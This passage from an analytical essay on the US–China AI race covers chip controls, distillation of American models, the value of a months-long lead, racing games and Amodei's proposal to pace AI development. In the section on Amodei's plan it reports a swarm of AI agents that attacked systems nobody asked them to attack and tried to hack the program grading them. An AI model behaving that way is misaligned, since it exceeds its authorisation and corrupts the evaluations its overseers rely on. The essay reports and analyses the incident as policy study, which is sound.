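The rule also helps separate the effects of chips from those of institutions, because Chinese developers share a government but depend on foreign chips to different degrees. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If Moonshot falls behind in 2027 and DeepSeek does not, their shared government can't explain the difference.

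Huawei's chips will not easily fill the gap. According to Tom's Hardware, its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50 quadrillion. The Ascend also has half the memory and moves data about a fifth as fast. Triolo doubts that Chinese factories can yet supply enough computing capacity for training and calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long runs.

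Some critics think export controls help China by forcing it to build its own industry. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025) argued this after Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which needed only eight Nvidia chips to run. But running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, and those eight chips were American. GLM-4.6, released that September, was still nine to thirteen months behind on Epoch AI's index. The critics' argument is stronger over the long run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen at first, but that Chinese AI could later become harder to disrupt from outside.

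### Electricity, data, talent and money

Chips are only one input to AI. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that Americans exaggerate China's advantages in other inputs.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian says that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory. Still, cheap power lets China run less efficient chips. It would take at least 17 of Huawei's new chips to match one Nvidia Rubin on raw speed, and China could probably supply the electricity for them more easily than it could make them.

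Qian also doubts that China has better data for language models. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and companies such as Tencent keep their platforms closed to outsiders, so Chinese and American developers train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. They increasingly differ in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model for particular kinds of work. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent in late 2026. Post-training needs specialised exercises and expert answers, and the Chinese industry that sells them is young. A stronger model's answers can be used instead, which gives Chinese developers a reason to copy them.

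Talent retention is the best evidence that America's lead comes from its institutions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. In the same year people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States. The sample of 100 leaves out researchers who returned to China before 2019 or moved to America later, so it shows how well America kept one group rather than how talent flows now.

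Newer figures look worse for America. Stanford's 2026 index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Both findings can be true, because a country can keep most of its earlier immigrants while attracting few new ones. If this continues, the argument that free societies attract more talent will weaken, even though America is still freer than China.

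Researchers also have reasons other than freedom to stay in America. Qian writes that Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American laboratories and have too few chips for researchers to try their own ideas. Some of America's advantage in talent therefore comes from its chips and money.

America's lead in AI investment also has mixed causes. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to Stanford figures in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which implies about $12 billion for China. Chinese government funds spent $184 billion on AI between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year on average. They probably spend more now, but even several times as much would leave a large gap. Secure property rights and open financial markets help explain why investors prefer the United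 States. But money is less useful to a company that isn't allowed to buy the best equipment. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

### Copying American models

Developers often use distillation legitimately, by training a small model on the answers of their own larger one. American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

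On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that they took billions of tokens of output, often through resellers that hid who was making the requests, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

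The Chinese government called the accusations "unfounded" and said that many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But eight of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later updates to both models, but one of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until late September 2025.

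The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the government's export order kept it offline from 12 June until at least the end of the month. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks before then. Data collected in that time could have helped with post-training but could hardly account for the whole model.

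Even so, copying on a large scale probably did happen. Anthropic says it observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and it and OpenAI have since tightened their defences. Anonymous sources told Reuters that these defences slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. This contradicts Moonshot's public account, at least for its recent work. If the sources are right, some of the ability that made Chinese models look close to the frontier came from copying.

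It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The analyst scaling01 thinks distillation may be a cause, but also suggests that catching up is easier than leading and that Chinese firms may train specifically for visible tests. American chip policy had also loosened that year, so better access to chips would fit the timing equally well.

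A firm with few chips has a strong reason to copy under any government, so copying is not clear support for Frey's theory, in which followers exploit what others invent. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies say that distillation reduces the need for compute, electricity and basic research. Kyle Chan thinks that defences against copying mostly affect post-training and the smaller releases between flagships, while losing rented compute would affect pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a new flagship. The two measures arrived within months of each other, so their effects will be harder to tell apart.

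### Do better ideas need more chips?

The institutional explanation gains support from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic wants tight controls on chips, so it had no obvious reason to play down the importance of compute. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the research organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's finding covers only well-defined tasks in one company.

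If ideas matter most, free societies should lead, because they are supposed to have better ones. The largest recent change in the trend does favour the United States. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. But the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1-mini four months after its release.

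But Chinese developers have had original ideas too. Reinforcement learning often uses a second model, called a critic, to predict how well each attempt should do. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a method that needs no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that do better than the group's average. This saves compute, as one would expect of a method developed by engineers with few chips. GRPO is original, although it improved a kind of model that OpenAI had released first.

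Kaplan also wrote that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes it hard to separate a lead in ideas from a lead in chips. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many changes and keeping those that work. Suppose that one experiment in a hundred succeeds in every laboratory. A laboratory with enough compute for 700 experiments will make about seven discoveries, and one with enough for 100 will make about one. The first will look far more inventive even though its researchers are no better. If free institutions help, they should raise the success rate, perhaps by letting researchers pursue ideas that their managers dislike. Outsiders see the successful methods but rarely the failed experiments, so they can't calculate that rate.

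Some ideas also become valuable only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the networks it replaced grew as developers used more compute. A laboratory that could run only small tests might underestimate such an idea or reject it. On this evidence, Kaplan's claim weakens the view that America leads because it does bigger training runs, but not the view that it leads because it has more chips.

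### Who makes the chips

The chips are partly a product of institutions, since the companies behind them are mostly in democracies. If open markets and secure property rights explain why those companies make better chips than Chinese companies do, then freedom helped to produce America's lead, even if the whole gap between American and Chinese models comes from compute.

Taiwan's chip industry began under authoritarian rule, which weakens that claim. In 1987 the government provided almost half of the money to found TSMC, which now makes most advanced chips.

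America's lead in chips also depends on its export controls. Without them, Chinese firms could buy the same chips as American firms, and free institutions would have to produce a lead in some other way. The controls need cooperation from companies and governments abroad, and some of it comes from pressure rather than shared values. Washington can regulate foreign data centres because their chips use American technology, and the new licensing rules apply to Singapore and Malaysia whether or not those governments agree.

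A war over Taiwan could test the two explanations, because it could cut off most of America's new AI chips without changing its constitution. If America's lead came mainly from chips, it would then start to shrink. A China that made equally good chips at home would provide the opposite test, but that is further away. Despite heavy state investment, China's chips are still much slower than Nvidia's, as the institutional explanation would predict. But export controls may also explain the gap, since the Dutch government has not allowed ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, to sell them to China since 2019.

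## How much a lead of a few months is worth

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to nine months, depending on the test and when they are compared. In most industries a lag that short would hardly matter. People who think it could settle the race to AGI expect AI to improve so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability, and expect whoever is ahead then to be able to dominate everyone else.

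### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose ability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured puts the leader about 2.2 times ahead if the doubling time is six months, and about 11 times ahead if it is two months.

| Ability doubles every | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
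| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 11 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times | 4,096 times |

We can only estimate what a lead of a few months is worth if we can measure AI ability. METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks the best models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that measure, a developer with a seven-month lead would have models that could finish tasks about twice as long as its rival's could, but nobody knows how to translate that into industrial or military advantage.

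While the doubling time stays the same, the follower reaches every level seven months after the leader, and the ratio between their levels doesn't change. The ratio grows only if progress speeds up for the leader first.

Recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Suppose both developers double their AI's ability every six months until it can do AI research without human help, and every month after that. If the leader reaches this threshold seven months early, it will have doubled seven more times when the follower gets there, and will be 128 times ahead. But if the gains run out after five doublings, the leader stops at 32 times the threshold and the follower catches up a year after the leader crossed it, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that year.

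AI may have started to speed up its own development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. How far this will go is much less clear, because research also takes chips, and a thousand extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for computers.

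### Turning ability into power

In 2014 Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Aschenbrenner's case for the free world depends on superintelligence providing such an advantage.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability, where perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but do little to one at level 29. Reaching a level first would then be worth little unless the rival was far behind. People who want to race seem to assume instead that at some level a country can dominate any rival even one level below.

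Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI was unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. Armies need drones and other weapons in large numbers, and factories take time to make them. A country with a seven-month lead might have much better designs but hardly any weapons built from them.

The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, but in that time communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A lead in AI might likewise achieve little if whoever held it were unwilling to attack.

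AI could be more decisive than the first atomic bombs if it let a country disarm a nuclear rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI might find the submarines and missiles a country relies on to retaliate. But the attack would have to be almost perfect. If the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. On average, three would be left to fall on the attacker's cities. At 99.9 per cent per warhead, the chance that none survives rises to about 74 per cent, but the attacker still has about a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

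A leader must also stop rivals from stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, the highest of which would prevent theft by the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. A rival that stole a model's weights could close the gap almost at once if it had the chips and skill to use them.

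### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could produce so much that other countries stopped mattering.

Take a country with 30 per cent of world output that grows 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows 3 per cent. After t years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

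(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (1.30 ÷ 1.03)^t.

This ratio reaches 9, or 90 per cent of world output, after about 13 years, when the country's economy would be about 30 times its original size. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year during its fastest long period of growth.

The result depends on the two growth rates staying far apart. If the rest of the world grew 15 per cent a year, the leader would need about 25 years. If the rest copied the technology and matched the leader's 30 per cent growth after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at 58 per cent. If they matched it after seven months, the share would stop at about 33 per cent, three percentage points above where it began. A few months' lead in technology therefore adds very little to the leader's share by this route unless something stops the rest of the world from copying it.

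Forethought's own argument doesn't require one country to have better technology for long. At present, output grows by a roughly constant percentage, partly because the number of workers doesn't rise much when a country gets richer. With AGI and robots, a country could spend its output on making more workers, who would make more output, and so on. Bigger economies would then grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

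Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one economy begins twice as large as another and grows at 10 per cent a year, so the smaller one grows at 5. After five years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller, after eight years six times, and after nine years 11 times. In the tenth year the formula gives it infinite output, so the formula can only describe growth before some physical limit takes over. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

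Trade makes the argument harder to apply to one country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output at the start, which the United States and its allies already have. The United States might also reach that share alone. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar jump would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

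Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for things like advanced chips, which no country can make by itself. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of world output and might accept the loss if its economy were doubling every year.

The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is that rivals could copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems easier to build, even though the company published little about the method. Rivals can take apart any robot or phone they can buy. American AI would probably be most productive if it were also used with foreign workers and factories, since most of the world's are outside the United States. It might help German workers build better robots with German machines, for example, and those robots would be in Germany.

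To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from competing for some of the most profitable sales in their history. Forethought thinks that a free country would find this very difficult. Many Americans would dislike excluding other democracies and making themselves poorer to dominate. The effort would be more plausible for a group that had seized power in a coup, or for an alliance that shut out only authoritarian countries, as chip export controls already do to some extent. Economic dominance therefore seems to require the leader to restrict private trade that free societies usually protect.

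A single company would avoid some of these problems because it can decide for itself what to sell, but even with a monopoly on frontier AI it would need machines. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's (2⁹ = 512). Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, and at that pace overtaking them would take more than eight years. Forethought later raised the odds that a company could succeed, because the company's AI might by then be far better than AGI. But the government would have strong reasons to step in as the company became an industrial power.

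A country that claimed the resources of the solar system beyond Earth while it was ahead could keep its advantage permanently, even after others caught up on technology, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources.

### The case that the gains go to whoever spreads AI best

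Ding bases his argument that diffusion matters more than breakthroughs on the history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He compares three industrial revolutions and finds that the winners were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. In the second revolution, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States did better overall because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another.

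A technology can take decades to spread even where people know it works, so a lead of seven months in inventing the electric motor would have made little difference. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power in American factories. Owners had arranged their buildings around one steam engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained the most from electricity only after rearranging those buildings.

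An opinion article in The Cipher Brief applies this reasoning to the contest with China. It argues that AI improves continuously, so no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage, and that the economic benefit goes to whoever first spreads AI across industries. Chinese firms seldom try to have the best model and compete on price, quantity and speed instead. Armies, too, need certified models built into working systems more than they need the newest model. The article puts America's lead at two or three months, shorter than most measurements.

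Ding's history may be a poor guide to AGI in one respect, because electricity needed trained people to install it, whereas AGI could do much of the engineers' work itself. The country with the best AI might then also be the quickest to adopt it. But adoption would still be slow where it depends on new machinery, permits and customers' trust.

A "good enough" model is good enough only while the gap stays small. A bank may not care if its model is 1.5 times behind the best, but it would probably care if the model were 128 times behind, and so would an army facing the better one. So whether Ding or Aschenbrenner is right depends a good deal on whether recursive self-improvement speeds up progress as sharply as Aschenbrenner expects.

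### How the contenders spread it

American companies spread AI by selling it. Because several of them compete, none can hold back a useful product for long without losing customers. They sell almost everywhere the law allows, which spreads AI quickly but also spreads the gains far beyond the United States. Inside the country, adoption depends on the separate decisions of thousands of managers. The armed forces are slow to adopt AI, and according to The Cipher Brief, they can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model.

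The Chinese state can push adoption harder. According to the article, China's licensing reviews help the government deploy models sooner, and the country accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. But Chinese models spread abroad mostly through commercial competition. Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud services, and developers have downloaded them more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. Downloads don't show how many people use a model or whether anybody earns money from it. Officials can order a factory to adopt AI, but it may not be useful there.

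A decentralised group can spread a model most widely because it can publish the weights and let anyone run them, but it earns the least from doing so. Hospitals and factories want someone to install a system, repair it and accept responsibility when it fails. For Linux, companies such as Red Hat, which IBM bought for $34 billion in 2019, did much of that work. If open-weight AI follows the same path, the technology would spread without an owner, and companies would earn most of the money.

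### What a rival could do about it

A country that expects to lose the race can try to stop the leader instead of catching up. According to a theory called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate through AI will provoke its rivals into sabotaging its projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. In theory, this threat would deter every state from trying. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the principle that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

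A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Deterrence would also require each side to know when the other was about to succeed. A test explosion shows that a country has the bomb, but a laboratory could develop self-improving AI without anyone outside noticing.

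*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both sabotage. The incentives get worse when the games include "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play or the chance of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when the games include growing dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

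Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI at any speed, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would do this by making its AI systems harder to disrupt and preparing to counter whatever its adversaries build. This strategy makes the most sense if a few months' lead would not be decisive.

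### RAND's game, with numbers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game in which two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the gain from adopting AGI that someone else invented. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

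Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. (These numbers are an illustration; Abraham and colleagues kept the symbols.) The expected payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first:

| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to the baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Whatever country 2 does, country 1 gains by accelerating, since 74 is more than 60 and 50 is more than 26. Country 2 is in the same position. Both accelerate and get 50, although both would have had 60 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

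(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 24 here. If the danger c rises from 10 to 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 54, less than the 60 it gets by holding back. It is then stable for both countries to hold back, but also for both to race, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which the main difficulty is trust. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, compares the AI race to a nuclear first strike, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but strike first if the other is going to strike.

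In this model, A − B is the value of being first, which Aschenbrenner and Ding disagree about. If the technology spreads easily and the second country gets 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 24 to 6, which is less than the original danger of 10. Two governments that both believed Ding could therefore agree to go slowly even if they thought the danger was modest, while a government that believed Aschenbrenner would race unless it thought the danger was very large.

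Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. If C is the return when both hold back and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone, holding back remains stable as long as

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the first set of numbers, the second bracket is 14. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each round, holding back has to be worth about 1.6 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is one in two, it has to be worth 14 more. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far away. They are harder to keep if faster development brings in more money along the way, as one would expect for companies selling AI.

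The model treats the two countries as equals who agree about the stakes, but the United States is ahead, and the two governments may see the dangers quite differently. Abraham and colleagues list these among the model's limits, and conclude that any agreement would need ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar game to argue against racing. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries that both race get 2 each, then cut this to 1 to allow for the dangers of a race. Racing is still each country's best choice, because it gives 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on two other points. One is that a country's choices affect its rival's, so holding back may persuade the rival to do the same. The other is that catastrophe may be worse than losing, in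 which case racing against a rival that also races could be worth less than 0.

They argue that speed also makes winning less valuable. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Even AI that obeys its owner wouldn't prevent a frightened rival from starting a war, so the winner could still lose a great deal.

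### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a plan for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI's improvement without stopping it. He was worried by the recent acceleration and by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

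His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some such agreements raise legal problems. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify that those governments complied.

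Amodei thinks the lead over China limits the second step. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and cut their speed in half, while Chinese developers continue as before. The gap closes by half a month each month, so the two are level after 14 months. By then American AI would have made seven months' worth of progress, and the slowdown would have given safety researchers seven extra months.

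Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. A seven-month lead is too short for that, so his plan needs either a much larger lead or China's cooperation. American developers may be able to slow down for longer than he suggests, because part of China's progress seems to come from copying American models. If so, Chinese developers would also slow down when there was less to copy.

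Two of Amodei's competitors supported the plan. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* reports that Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI intended to adopt independent evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk's support is more surprising, because his AI business was behind both Amodei's and Altman's, and a shared speed limit hurts a company that is trying to catch up more than one in the lead.

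President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Beijing objected for different reasons to an essay in which Amodei called Chinese leadership in AI a grave danger. He asked Washington to keep its chip controls, but also said that global pacing would need China's cooperation. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering" would only disrupt attempts to govern AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". From Beijing's point of view, China would have to accept a common limit on the pace of AI development under this plan while the United States stops it from buying the best chips.

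The two governments have made some progress since. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A hotline would help two governments that already trust each other's reports of an accident, but it wouldn't let either check how fast the other is developing AI.

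### How far ahead is far enough?

Qian objects that no lead will ever feel large enough for the leader to slow down. On a visit to Washington, she heard from several people that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. She infers from American policies that the implicit answer is always "larger".

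Qian points out that China has trailed on general measures of ability for the past year, yet many Americans believe it is catching up or about to win. She thinks this is because they count other things as part of the race, such as China's electricity, its returning researchers or the popularity of its open models, and because fear of losing leads them to accept weak evidence. A new American lead wouldn't change any of this. Qian also notes that one way to widen the lead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to restrain.

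Qian may underestimate how rational the fear is. If nobody knows whether ability will double every six months or every month, nobody knows how much danger a given lead guards against. A government could still set a target, such as making American models four times as capable as Chinese ones. That would take a 12-month lead if ability doubles every six months, but only four months if it doubles every two. So a government that wants a fixed margin of ability needs fewer months of lead as AI progress speeds up. Amodei's safety researchers, however, need time to study each new model, and faster progress gives them less of it.

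## Whether freedom still pays once machines do the work

Slower progress would help safety researchers, and free societies may also need the time to protect their own freedom. The case for a lead by the free world assumes that the winner would stay free, which some writers doubt. They argue that rulers came to share power with ordinary people because they needed them as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and that AI will reduce that need in every country, including the winner.

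### Why rulers shared power

Von Knebel begins by asking why rulers, who seldom want to give up power, have cooperated to some degree in most transitions to democracy, and why those transitions have rarely been reversed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Industrial growth reduced what the rich stood to lose from democracy. It often narrowed the gap between them and the poor, so voters had less reason to demand radical redistribution. It also gave the rich wealth that, unlike land, they could move. An investor can build his next factory in another country, which limits how heavily voters can tax him.

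Governments also needed large armies. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, and von Knebel argues that rulers found it easier to recruit soldiers and raise taxes if they offered political rights in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in February 1918, during the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

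The timing has other explanations, though. Germany and Austria gave women the vote in November 1918 because defeat had brought down their emperors, and the new governments did not need to recruit soldiers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Stalin raised an army of millions without letting its soldiers choose a government. A ruler who needs soldiers may offer them the vote, but he may also use fear, so an army of machines would remove only one of several reasons for democracy.

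Von Knebel is more doubtful that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens. Across countries, gun ownership is only weakly related to democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, and they still needed NATO's air support to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a narrow test, since people can also threaten a ruler by striking or by filling a square that soldiers refuse to clear. Automated police would carry out the order to clear it. Von Knebel notes that rulers might fear the public again if autonomous weapons became cheap enough for ordinary people to own, although criminals and terrorists would have them too.

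Employers and governments also needed educated workers, which gave them a reason to pay for schools. Von Knebel admits that no single factory owner gained much, because schooling takes decades to bring returns and its benefits spread widely. The effect may be clearer for whole countries. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. A country that relies on AI might need a few thousand excellent engineers but have no economic reason to educate everyone else.

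Von Knebel thinks the advantage democracies are most likely to lose is their better grasp of information, because AI could let an autocrat process a whole country's data centrally. This depends on whether people who fear the government still supply honest data.

Researchers disagree about how easily democracies collapse. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once a slide towards autocracy has begun, and that wealth helps to prevent such a slide but not to stop one that has begun. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which uses evidence from 1920 to 2019, found that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down, and that wealth and competition between parties protected them. The results probably differ partly because the studies use different definitions of when a decline starts. Neither study covers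 a rich country where most people have no paid work, and it is unclear whether wealth would protect democracy there.

### Living on machines instead of taxpayers

Oil states are the closest existing examples of countries whose income depends little on most people's work. Several Gulf monarchies became rich and stayed authoritarian. Von Knebel argues that this happened because oil wells cannot move abroad, so rulers who shared power might lose their wealth to the voters. These rulers can also buy support with public services. He suspects that such autocracies could be the most stable, because they would have some of the popular support that democracies enjoy.

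Some writers fear an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people worse than countries with varied economies. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work gains from anything that raises their earnings, such as schools, roads and fair courts. If it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would gain more from power stations. Companies that didn't need staff would also have no reason to offer good pay.

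Government accounts would show some of this happening. Taxes on company profits provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The curse would be taking hold if other countries started to depend on AI companies for revenue the way oil states depend on oil.

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. Deaths of small children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that oil-rich rulers spend more on welfare when they face a serious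 threat of revolt. If so, Oman's ruler built hospitals partly because he feared revolt, and AI surveillance could weaken that motive by making rulers less afraid.

Norway avoided the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when it discovered oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Oil has tended to make countries less democratic, but not those that were strongly democratic beforehand. This suggests that the institutions a country has when AGI arrives will matter a great deal. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government hardly needed its people.

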